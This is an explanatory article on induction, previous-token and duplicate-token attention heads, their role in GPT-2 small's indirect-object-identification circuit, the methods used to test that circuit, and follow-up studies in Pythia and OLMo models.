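# Induction heads inside larger circuits in GPT-2 and other language models

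## What are induction, previous-token and duplicate-token heads?

A language model such as GPT-2 predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next. GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of model in which attention heads carry information from one token to another. GPT-2 small, the smallest version, has twelve layers with twelve heads in each. Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within that layer, counting both from zero, so head 5.5 is head 5 of layer 5.

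Most attention heads are hard to describe briefly, but a few do something simple. A previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it. A duplicate-token head attends from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token. An induction head attends from a token to whatever followed that token's earlier occurrence, and usually makes the model more likely to predict it again. All three types are part of a 26-head mechanism that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model uses this mechanism to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

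### The residual stream and the attention head

A transformer keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each position in the text. In GPT-2 the vector starts as the sum of an embedding for the token and an embedding for its position. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers communicate only through it. A head in layer 7 can read what a head in layer 2 added, unless something in between deletes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128, so different heads can write in different directions without interfering.

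A layer also contains an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Only attention heads move information between positions, so any mechanism that detects a repeated word must use them.

A head computes three vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. To set how much position *t* takes from an earlier position *s*, the head multiplies the query at *t* with the key at *s*. It does this for every position up to and including *t*, and a softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. To say that a head "attends to" a position means that the weight there is large. The head then adds up the values in those proportions, passes the sum through an output matrix *W*ₒ, and adds the result to the residual stream at *t*:

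weight(*t*, *s*) = softmax over *s* of (query*ₜ* · key*ₛ*)

output*ₜ* = *W*ₒ × Σ*ₛ* weight(*t*, *s*) × value*ₛ*

Queries and keys thus determine which positions a head attends to, and values and the output matrix determine what it writes. These two parts use different matrices, so one can study either while holding the other fixed. Elhage and colleagues call the first part the query-key circuit and the second the output-value circuit.

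### How two heads complete a repeated phrase

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". An induction head promotes "sat" as the next word. Counting the full stop as a token, the first "cat" is at position 2, "sat" at position 3 and the second "cat" at position 9. The pattern is usually written [A][B]...[A], where [A] is "cat" and [B] is "sat".

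One head working alone on the embeddings cannot do this. Its score for position 3 depends on the word at position 3 and the word at position 9, and nothing about the word "sat" reveals that "cat" came before it. For this reason one-layer models have no induction heads. Two heads in different layers can manage it:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from position 3 to position 2 and writes into the stream at position 3 the information that the preceding token is "cat". It does the same everywhere, so position 4 now carries the information that "sat" precedes it, and so on.
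2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys. Its key matrix reads the directions in which the previous-token head wrote, so the key at position 3 represents "cat" and not "sat". The query at position 9 also represents "cat". The two match, and the head attends from position 9 to position 3.
3. The value at position 3 represents the word actually there. The head copies it to position 9, which raises the logit of "sat".

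The algebra is short. Write *e*ₛ for the embedding of the token at position *s*, *P* for the matrix through which the previous-token head copies, and *M* for the induction head's combined query and key matrix. Leaving everything else out, the stream at position *s* contains *e*ₛ + *P* *e*ₛ₋₁, and the induction head's score from *t* to *s* is

*e*ₜ · *M* *e*ₛ + *e*ₜ · *M* *P* *e*ₛ₋₁

The second term compares the current token with the token *before* position *s*. If training has made *MP* give a high score when the two are the same, the head finds what followed any earlier occurrence of the current token, whatever that token is, without needing a stored table of which word tends to follow which.

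In this arrangement, which Elhage and colleagues call key composition, or K-composition, the output of one head feeds into the key of a later head. In query composition it feeds into the later head's query, and in value composition it feeds into the value. Key and query composition affect which positions the later head attends to, while value composition affects the information it moves from those positions.

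In small models without MLPs, this account describes previous-token heads very well. It also covers most of what induction heads do, but leaves a sizeable part unexplained. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reported a test on two-layer models. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the predictive performance lost by removing the head. For the induction head, an idealised pattern that attended only to the first token and to exact [A][B]...[A] matches recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%.

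### Prefix matching and copying

Researchers first used the name "induction head" for a cluster of behaviours that tended to occur together. Olsson and colleagues then fixed a definition. On a sequence of random tokens that repeats, an induction head must show two properties:

- **Prefix matching:** the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. This is a fact about where it looks, and it depends on queries and keys.
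- **Copying:** the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. This is a fact about what it promotes, and it depends on values and the output matrix.

Real heads show prefix matching and copying to varying degrees, so the label "induction head" describes one end of a continuum. Prefix matching is the distinctive part, since copying is common. In a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, ten of the twelve heads did significant copying.

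This attention pattern can also be useful without copying. If a head attends from the second "cat" to "sat" but writes something other than "sat", its attention still reflects that "cat" has occurred before and where. Later heads can use that position if the head's output carries it. In the sentence about Mary and John, the word after the first "John" is "went". Promoting "went" after the second "John" wouldn't help the model identify who received the drink, but information that "John" is the repeated name would help a lot.

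Olsson and colleagues used a narrow definition of induction heads to argue for a much broader claim, that these heads account for most in-context learning. They define in-context learning as the improvement in a model's predictions as the preceding text grows longer. They had causal evidence for their claim in small attention-only models and mainly correlational evidence in large ones. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) adds a causal test in widely used models. Removing the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores damaged learning from examples in the prompt far more than removing the same share of heads at random.

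The matching need not be literal. In a 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that passes the random-token test and also, when given the same sentence in English, French and German, attends to the earlier word whose translation comes next. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from "concept-level" induction heads that copy whole words or meanings. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) showed that, in small transformers trained on artificial sequences, an induction head also gives weight to partial matches of the recent context, and that this weight grows exponentially with the overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes induction heads as parts of wider circuits whose features spread across layers.

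### Duplicate-token heads

At the second "cat", a duplicate-token head attends to the first "cat", at position 2. It compares the current token with the token at the attended position. Both are available from the embeddings, so it doesn't need an earlier head. In the algebra above, the term *e*ₜ · *M* *e*ₛ is enough. A duplicate-token head can therefore be in the first layer, as head 0.1 is in GPT-2 small. An induction head of the kind described above needs an earlier layer to prepare its keys.

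An induction head attends to the word after an earlier occurrence of the current word and may copy that next word, while a duplicate-token head attends to the earlier occurrence itself. Copying the repeated word would add no information, because it is already available at the current position. The new information is that the word appeared earlier, and where. Wang and colleagues therefore hypothesise that duplicate-token heads copy the *position* of the earlier occurrence.

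A duplicate-token head can also provide the input to an induction head. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 has this second route to induction, which they call pointer arithmetic. An earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and copies its position embedding forward. The induction head's query then shifts that position by one, from 2 to 3 in the example, and the head attends there. This is query composition, and it works only in models that add position information to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does. Two heads may therefore produce the same attention pattern by different mechanisms, so the pattern alone is not enough to identify the mechanism.

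### Scoring heads on repeated random tokens

To find out which heads in a model are of which type, researchers feed it nonsense. Wang and colleagues drew 100 tokens uniformly at random from GPT-2's vocabulary and repeated the sequence once, giving 200 tokens. Random tokens rule out a head that merely attends to words that plausibly follow the current one, since in such a sequence nothing plausibly follows anything. For each head they then averaged the attention between positions at a fixed distance:

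| Score | Attention from the token at position *i* to | In the "cat" example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | position *i* − 1 | from "sat" to the "cat" before it |
| Duplicate | position *i* − 100, the same token in the first half | from the second "cat" to the first |
| Induction | position *i* − 99, the token after that one | from the second "cat" to "sat" |

In GPT-2 small, heads 4.11 and 2.2 have the highest previous-token scores of all 144 heads. Heads 3.0 and 0.1 rank in the top three for duplicate-token score, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 rank in the top five for induction score.

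These scores measure only attention, so a high induction score shows that a head does prefix matching but not that it copies. To test copying, Wang and colleagues measured how far each head's output pointed towards the next token in the repeated sequence, and found heads 5.5 and 6.9 among the twenty that contributed most. This measure covers only a head's direct effect on the model's output, so a head that acts through other heads could have a large effect and still score low. A high score on nonsense text also doesn't show that a head takes part in any particular task. Researchers have to intervene in the model to establish that.

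### Circuits and how researchers test them

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for a given behaviour. The previous-token head, the induction head and the connection from the first head's output to the second head's key form a small circuit for completing repeated phrases. If a proposed circuit is correct, disabling everything outside it should preserve the behaviour, and disabling the circuit itself should impair it. Few circuits pass both tests cleanly, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of a behaviour's variance.

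One measure of the model's performance in these tests is the *logit difference*, which is the model's score, or logit, for the right answer minus its logit for a chosen wrong one. If "Mary" gets a logit of 15 and "John" gets 12, the difference is 3, which makes "Mary" about twenty times as probable as "John". A component that raises both logits equally doesn't change the difference, so the measure isolates the choice between the two names.

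*Ablation* means removing a component's contribution and seeing what changes. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a set of reference sentences. Setting the output to zero is cruder, because later components may rely on the average output as a constant, and they found that it gave noisy results. If a head's output encodes that a name is John, mean ablation removes *which* name it is but keeps the information that it is a name.

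For their main results, Olsson and colleagues used a variant of ablation that removes a head but forces all later heads to keep their original attention patterns. Ablating a previous-token head this way leaves the induction head still attending to "sat", so the experiment misses the previous-token head's influence on the induction head's keys, which the circuit depends on.

*Path patching*, which Wang and colleagues introduced for language models, tests one connection at a time. Suppose researchers want to know whether the previous-token head supplies the induction head's key in the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". They first run the model on this text and on an altered one that begins "The dog sat", and store the results. They then rerun the original text with the previous-token head's output taken from the altered text and every other head held at its original output, and record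 the key that the induction head would now compute at "sat". Finally, they run the original text again, replacing only that key and letting everything after it proceed normally. If the logit of "sat" falls, the connection was carrying information that the induction head used to match the second "cat" to the first.

The answer depends on how the text is altered. Changing "cat" to "dog" tests whether the connection carries the identity of the preceding word, which changing "mat" to "rug" would not test because the key at "sat" would stay the same. For the sentences about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues substituted three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the repetition.

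## What do induction heads do in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification?

In indirect object identification (IOI), a model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling in first names, places and objects, each one token long, and putting the two names in either order. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit for the indirect object was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the subject, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

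Five positions matter in the example:

- **IO** is "Mary", the indirect object.
- **S1** is the first "John".
- **S1+1** is the token after it, "went".
- **S2** is the second "John".
- **END** is the last token, "to", where the model predicts the next word.

A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. GPT-2 small's circuit does roughly this, and its induction heads help detect the repeated name.

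### The 26 heads

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the circuit backwards. They first found the heads that directly affect the logits at END, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the first layers.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 |
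| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO, but lowers its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | varies |

The backup name movers do little until someone removes the regular ones. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

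The labels fit some heads better than others. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 pass the random-token tests for induction, and 0.1 and 3.0 pass the one for duplicate tokens. Wang and colleagues call 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" because these heads also spread their attention over other tokens. Head 5.8, for example, gives S1+1 an attention weight of less than 0.1.

Head 5.1 is also an induction head in layer 5, but it is not in the circuit. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that it mostly responds when at least two tokens in a row match an earlier passage. When they broke up such matches so that only one token still matched, its average attention to the induction target fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still averaged 0.43. Usually only the name repeats in an IOI sentence, which may be why the circuit includes 5.5 but not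 5.1.

### From the second "John" to "Mary"

In the example sentence, the circuit works as follows:

1. At "went", the previous-token heads attend to the first "John" and write that John precedes this position.
2. At the second "John", the induction heads find the match and attend to "went". The duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" directly. Both classes add their output to the residual stream at the second "John".
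3. At "to", the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy what the induction and duplicate-token heads wrote there. This is value composition.
4. The S-inhibition heads' output changes the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". They copy "Mary" and so raise its logit.

Wang and colleagues tested these links separately. The name movers attend to IO with an average weight of 0.59, and they copy names in general. In more than 95% of cases, the name at the attended position is among the five tokens they promote most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching the connection from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries made the name movers attend more to S1. Patching the induction heads' keys at "went" identified heads 2.2 and 4.11 as the main inputs. Patching the induction heads' queries had no significant effect,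 so the pointer-arithmetic route to induction does not seem to matter here.

The S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a signal that "John" has occurred before and of where it occurred. The induction heads' usual prediction, "went", does not help with this task.

### Position and token signals

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from "John" by passing on the name, which Wang and colleagues call the *token signal*, or the location of S1, which they call the *position signal*. To separate the two, they replaced the S-inhibition heads' output on the original sentences with the same heads' output on altered sentences.

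If the altered sentence has the same pattern but different names, the position signal stays correct and the token signal becomes irrelevant. If it begins "When John and Mary" and John still does the giving, the token signal stays correct, but the position signal now points to the place where "Mary" stands in the original. Making Mary the giver inverts both signals. Combining such changes gave these logit differences:

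| Token signal | Position signal correct | Position signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A sum of two effects fits the results well, with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 *S*ₚₒₛ + 0.99 *S*ₜₒₖ

Here *S*ₚₒₛ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is inverted. *S*ₜₒₖ is 1 if the token signal is correct, 0 if it is for an unrelated name and −1 if it is inverted. The position signal has more than twice the weight of the token signal. When both signals are inverted, the model favors "John" almost as strongly as it normally favors "Mary".

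Wang and colleagues then patched the induction and duplicate-token heads in the same way. Altering the position signal in these heads produced at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names while keeping their positions produced less than 8% of that drop. So these heads supply the position signal and almost none of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads may get the name from S2 itself, since they attend to that position and its residual stream includes the embedding of "John".

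An early mistake in the project gives some evidence for the repetition signal. The team first ablated heads by replacing their output with its average over IOI sentences, and removing the induction and duplicate-token heads seemed to have little effect. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so the average still carried that information. The effect appeared once the team averaged over sentences with three different names.

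These experiments left open what "position" means. Wang and colleagues expected the signal to encode mainly the distance between S1 and S2, because adding text before both names left the logit difference unchanged. Kissane and colleagues reached a different answer by training sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's output into many features of which only a few are active at once, and ablating the features of layer 5 one by one. The three features that had a notable effect on the task all respond to a repeated name, depending on whether it first appeared before or after "and".

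They checked this without the autoencoders by replacing the attention output of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with output from other sentences. Output from sentences with different names and extra text at the start and between S1 and S2, but with the repeated name on the same side of "and", preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured against setting the output to zero. Output from sentences that changed only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. The main signal therefore can't be the distance between the names or general information about which name came first.

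This result may also explain how an induction head encodes position. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John", the induction heads attend to "and" because it follows the first "John". If they copy it in the usual way, their output at S2 differs from what it would be if "went" followed the first "John". However, the experiments covered whole layers and did not test this explanation for individual heads.

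### How much the circuit depends on its early heads

To check that each head matters, Wang and colleagues removed heads from the circuit while keeping everything outside it ablated. The full circuit has a logit difference of 2.62 in these measurements.

| Class removed | Logit difference without it | After restoring one head |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 1.31 | 4.11: 2.28; 2.2: 1.75 |
| Induction | 0.97 | 5.5: 2.12; 6.9: 1.46 |
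| Duplicate-token | 0.60 | 0.1: 1.90; 0.10: 1.66; 3.0: 1.05 |

Induction heads and duplicate-token heads both detect a repeated name, but the circuit performs badly when either class is removed. One reason may be that ablation here replaces a head's output with its average on sentences where no name repeats, so the S-inhibition heads receive conflicting signals rather than just a weaker one. The results also fit the proposed order of the circuit. Removing the previous-token heads does about as much damage as removing the induction heads, or somewhat less, as expected if the previous-token heads work by setting up the induction heads.

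Head 5.5 accounts for most of the induction heads' contribution. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 contribute less, and Wang and colleagues could show the effect of these two heads clearly only after also removing the negative name movers.

### Does the circuit account for the model's behaviour?

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a circuit. *Faithfulness* means the circuit alone performs about as well as the whole model. *Completeness* means the circuit and the model still perform alike when the same heads are removed from both. *Minimality* means every head in the circuit contributes to its performance.

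The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the model's, a faithfulness of 87%. These figures imply a logit difference of about 3.10 for the full circuit, higher than the 2.62 in the ablation measurements, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

The 87% figure also depends heavily on how it is measured. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with other reasonable methods. Ablating individual connections at the positions the circuit specifies, which matches the hypothesis most closely, gave a median well over 100%. Substituting activations from single sentences instead of averages gave lower scores. Results also varied widely between sentences, so the circuit reproduces the model's average behaviour much better than its behaviour on a particular sentence.

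Minimality held up: every head had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. Completeness did not. The test removes a set of heads *K* from both the circuit *C* and the model *M* and compares their average logit differences, written *F*:

incompleteness = |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small values. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst cases, they found values up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. Each of the four sets they list mixes several classes and contains at least one induction head and one previous-token head. The unexplained part of the model's behaviour therefore extends beyond the late heads that copy names.

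*Causal scrubbing* is a more demanding test. It replaces activations throughout the model with activations from other inputs, chosen so that the replacement should make no difference if the proposed explanation is correct. A member of the team later applied it to this circuit, letting MLPs act freely along every path, and reported an average logit difference of 1.85, about half the original, with a standard deviation of 2.13. A stricter version, which allowed only direct connections between the circuit's heads, gave an average of 0.83.

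The circuit contains only attention heads, so the MLPs are an obvious gap. Ablating the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference. Each later MLP seems to matter little alone, but ablating all of them together lowers the logit difference to −1.1.

### Sentences that repeat both names

If the model suppresses whichever name occurs twice, repeating the indirect object should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives Mary something. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, and the logit difference fell to 1.23. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

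The prediction is only partly right, because the model still chose correctly in more than three quarters of these sentences. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the circuit alone did better than the whole model on similar sentences. With one extra mention of Mary, the logit difference was 2.12 for the model and 2.72 for the circuit. With two, it was 1.23 for the model and 3.17 for the circuit.

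The circuit's advantage came from how researchers test it. The original circuit includes input to the duplicate-token heads from S2 but not from a second "Mary", so the test ablates the signal that Mary is also a repeated name. As a result, the S-inhibition heads suppress only "John". Nainani and colleagues named this effect "S2 hacking" and traced it through duplicate-token head 3.0, induction heads 5.5 and 5.9, and S-inhibition head 8.6. In the intact model, these four heads respond about equally to the two repeated names.

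Restoring the missing connections made the circuit behave more like the model. The circuit needed 10 more connections for sentences with one extra mention of Mary and 20 more for sentences with two, but no new heads. The revised circuits reached 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference, respectively. So the same 26 heads handle both kinds of sentence, and the induction heads signal Mary's repetition as well as John's.

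The model must then choose which repeated name to suppress. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mainly to the second "John" even in the intact model, which helps explain why it usually answers correctly. The model also does better when Mary comes first. Nainani and colleagues link this to previous-token head 2.2, which strongly favours whichever name appears first.

A small test posted on a forum in 2026 suggests that detecting a repeated name is not enough to suppress it. The test compared 128 pairs of sentences in which John and Mary went either to "Mary Park" or to a park with an unrelated name, such as "Cedar Park". The duplicate-token heads responded to the extra "Mary" about as strongly as to a repeated subject. Yet "Mary Park" lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average, and the model still ranked the right name higher in 94.5% of cases, compared with 95.4% for the unrelated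 park names. The S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John". Which repetition affects the answer therefore depends largely on where these heads attend, and Wang and colleagues did not explain what determines that.

### Evidence from the weights

Wang and colleagues inferred the early heads' functions from attention patterns and interventions, but did not fully check them against the model's weights. They did not confirm that duplicate-token heads compare one token with another or copy position embeddings. They also did not verify in the weights that the previous-token heads feed the induction heads' keys, or work out how an induction head's output comes to encode position.

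*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) maps the connections between all 144 heads of GPT-2 small without using the IOI circuit as a guide. It finds that head 4.11 is the strongest source of key composition for every induction head it identifies.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) looked inside individual heads. They split each weight matrix into thousands of components, each reading one direction in its input and writing one direction in its output. They then examined which components are active on the sentence about Mary and John, and deleted some to see how attention changed.

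In duplicate-token head 3.0, a component that responds mainly to "John" appears on both the query and the key side. Deleting it greatly weakened the attention from the second "John" to the first, which supports the idea that this head compares tokens. Another component, in the head's output, responds to repeated names and repeated random tokens. This is good evidence that it signals repetition, but the tests did not cover whether it also encodes position.

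Previous-token head 4.11 uses both broad and name-specific components to attend from "went" to "John". The broad components are active on every token of this sentence except the first, and on roughly 9% or 23% of tokens in general text. The name-specific components respond to names and to tokens that follow names, and deleting them had the largest effect on this link. The head's output then encodes that "went" follows a name, and more specifically a name like John, James or Joan.

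Induction head 5.5 reads this information. Deleting a query component for names and a key component for tokens that follow names removed the head's attention from the second "John" to "went". But those two components can't fully explain the match, because "and" also follows a name in this sentence. To choose "went" over "and", the head has to distinguish John from Mary, but Cao and colleagues found no component for "the token after John". They suggest that splitting the matrices into more components might reveal one.

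## Do other models solve the same task with the same kinds of heads?

Researchers have given other models the same kind of sentence to find out whether GPT-2 small's use of induction heads is typical. Most of this work uses Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The developers trained each model on about 300 billion tokens of text and published 154 snapshots of it taken during training, so researchers can also see when each type of head develops.

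### Heads change while the algorithm stays

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, comparing normal sentences with ones in which Mary does the giving, because patching every connection in every training snapshot would have taken too long. They then searched for the smallest set of top-ranked connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

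The smallest model never learns the task. In most models, induction heads appear soon after about 2 billion tokens of training. Name movers follow at 2 to 8 billion tokens, as the model starts to solve the task or just before. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learn the task fastest, while the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models learn it about as fast as the 160-million one.

Individual heads continue to change after that. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped acting as one at 30 billion, but the model's performance stayed stable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists head 4.6 as an induction head among the 14 heads in the circuit at the end of training.

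To check whether the algorithm stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues used path patching to measure three links in each snapshot they tested:

- how much of the heads' direct effect on the logit difference comes from name movers and copy suppression heads, which lower the logits of names that earlier layers already favour;
- how much of the effect on the name movers comes from S-inhibition heads;
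- how much of the effect on the S-inhibition heads comes from induction and duplicate-token heads.

The first share was above 70% and the others were generally above 50%. All three stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed, at every model size from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

The third link, the one that involves induction heads, is the least specific. The team counted any relevant head with an above-average induction or duplicate-token score and confirmed the choice by looking at attention patterns. They reported a single figure for both types, so for most model sizes the induction heads' contribution can't be separated out. Pythia-160M's final circuit has no duplicate-token heads, so there the signal that a name has occurred before seems to come from induction heads 4.6, 4.11 and 5.0, but GPT-2 small's circuit performs badly without either type.

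The three links also leave out the previous-token heads. Pythia-160M's circuit has one, head 2.6, but its label is doubtful. Haklay and colleagues had an AI agent analyse the head, and the agent did not consistently find a previous-token pattern. They then checked 150 passages of ordinary text, where the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. It is therefore unclear whether this model's induction heads get their keys the same way GPT-2 small's do.

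Pythia also differs from GPT-2 small in the last step. Its copy suppression heads mostly lower the logit of the repeated name, which helps with the task, whereas GPT-2 small's negative name movers lower the logit of the correct name.

### Early in training, Pythia prefers the repeated name

Pythia models do worse than chance for a period before they learn the task. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that Pythia-160M preferred the right name in only 31.7% of sentences at its lowest point. It reached that point after 2,000 training steps, or about 4.2 billion tokens, when induction heads have usually appeared and name movers are still developing. Nine other training runs of the same model, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, had an average low point of 27.7%. Over the same period, the model's predictions of ordinary text kept improving.

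To find where the error came from, they replaced the residual stream at S2, the second "John", in layers 3 to 5 with the residual stream from a sentence in which Alice gives the drink, so that no name repeats. At the low point, this raised the logit difference from −0.75 to 0.20. At the end of training, it lowered the logit difference from 3.79 to −0.33. Information at S2 therefore worsens the model's performance early in training but later becomes essential.

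A random vector of the same length had almost the same effect, so the change came from losing what was at S2 and not from adding Alice. Random vectors at other positions gave these changes in logit difference:

| Position replaced | At the low point | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | +2.15 | +2.08 |
| S1+1 | −0.82 | −4.45 |
| S2 | +0.92 | −4.13 |
| IO | −3.54 | −9.06 |

In GPT-2 small, induction heads attend to S1+1, and by the end of training Pythia-160M also depends heavily on that position. This is consistent with an induction step, but replacing the contents of the position with a random vector destroys everything stored there, including information that other heads may need.

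Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the early error to a group of heads that copy the repeated name to END. They selected 21 of the 144 heads in Pythia-160M, using different sentences from those in the final test. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.80. When the researchers changed the name that the heads read at S1, the heads' output shifted towards the new name.

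They call these copying heads, and the heads do not perform induction. At the END position the current token is "to", so an induction head would attend to the word after the earlier "to", which is "the", rather than to a name.

Head 8.9, which Tigges and colleagues had classed as a copy suppression head, later corrects the error. Its attention weight from END to S2 is less than 0.01 at the low point, 0.85 a thousand steps later and 0.93 at the end of training. When Dahiya and Blondin put this head's final weights into the model at its low point, the logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, about 35% of the way to its final value. The same experiment with the corresponding heads closed 68% of the gap in the 410-million-parameter model and 41% in the 1-billion-parameter model.

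The model learns to copy the repeated name before it learns to suppress it. Even while it is still copying, it may have the information that the name is a repeat. *Detection Without Suppression*, an earlier workshop abstract, trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to tell from the residual stream at S2 whether the name had appeared before. The probes were right 99% of the time when the model's accuracy on the task was only 41%. However, probes reached about 89% on a model with random weights, so training accounts for little of that figure. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Still, the result shows that having the information at S2 is not enough if later heads don't act on it.

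The reversal at S2 also occurs in OLMo-1B, an open model trained separately from Pythia. Replacing the state at S2 raised OLMo-1B's logit difference by 0.04 early in training and lowered it by 5.14 at the end. Two separately trained GPT-2 models showed a similar reversal when Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of the first MLP. These tests don't show whether the models use the same types of heads.

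### Removing induction heads from larger models

The main evidence against a shared mechanism comes from Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*. Xu compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token. All three prefer the right name at least 99.6% of the time. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, ablated each type as a group, and measured how often the right name was still the most likely of all possible next tokens. The table gives the change in percentage points:

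| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |

Removing the induction heads barely affects performance in any of the three models. Removing the previous-token heads ruins Pythia's performance but improves the other two models' performance. Taken at face value, these results mean that the three models solve the task in different ways and that none of them needs induction heads.

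The experiment is a weak test of induction heads, though, because Xu replaced each head's output with its average over the IOI batch, where every sentence repeats a name. The average could therefore still contain the information that a name has occurred before. Wang and colleagues' first ablations in GPT-2 small had the same problem.

Other heads may also make up for the loss. Xu did not ablate duplicate-token heads, which could still detect the repeated name. Pythia 1B clearly has some redundancy. Removing its name movers alone raised accuracy by 7 points, but removing them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered it by 53 points and made the model prefer the wrong name on average. Venkatesh (2026) found in *Architecture, Not Scale* that induction itself can be spread over many heads. On repeated random tokens, doing 80% of the possible damage required removing 22 heads in Pythia-1.4B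 and 28 in Pythia-6.9B.

A large effect can also fail to show up in accuracy. Ablating OLMoE's S-inhibition heads barely changed its accuracy but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. Ablating the induction heads could have a similar effect.

The 82-point drop in Pythia is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that the previous-token heads work by passing information to induction heads. If they did, removing the induction heads should also lower accuracy sharply, unless other heads compensate. Pythia's previous-token heads are in layers 1 to 7, where ablation can disrupt much more than one circuit. On another task, Xu removed five random heads from a similar range of layers in Pythia 1B. Accuracy fell by 21 points on average, but results ranged from a 1-point gain to a 73-point loss.

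Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name only 57% of the time, while Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives an accuracy of 79.7%, though possibly on a stricter measure. The discrepancy is unexplained, but Xu's low baseline suggests a problem with the GPT-2 test, which may not have affected the three larger models.

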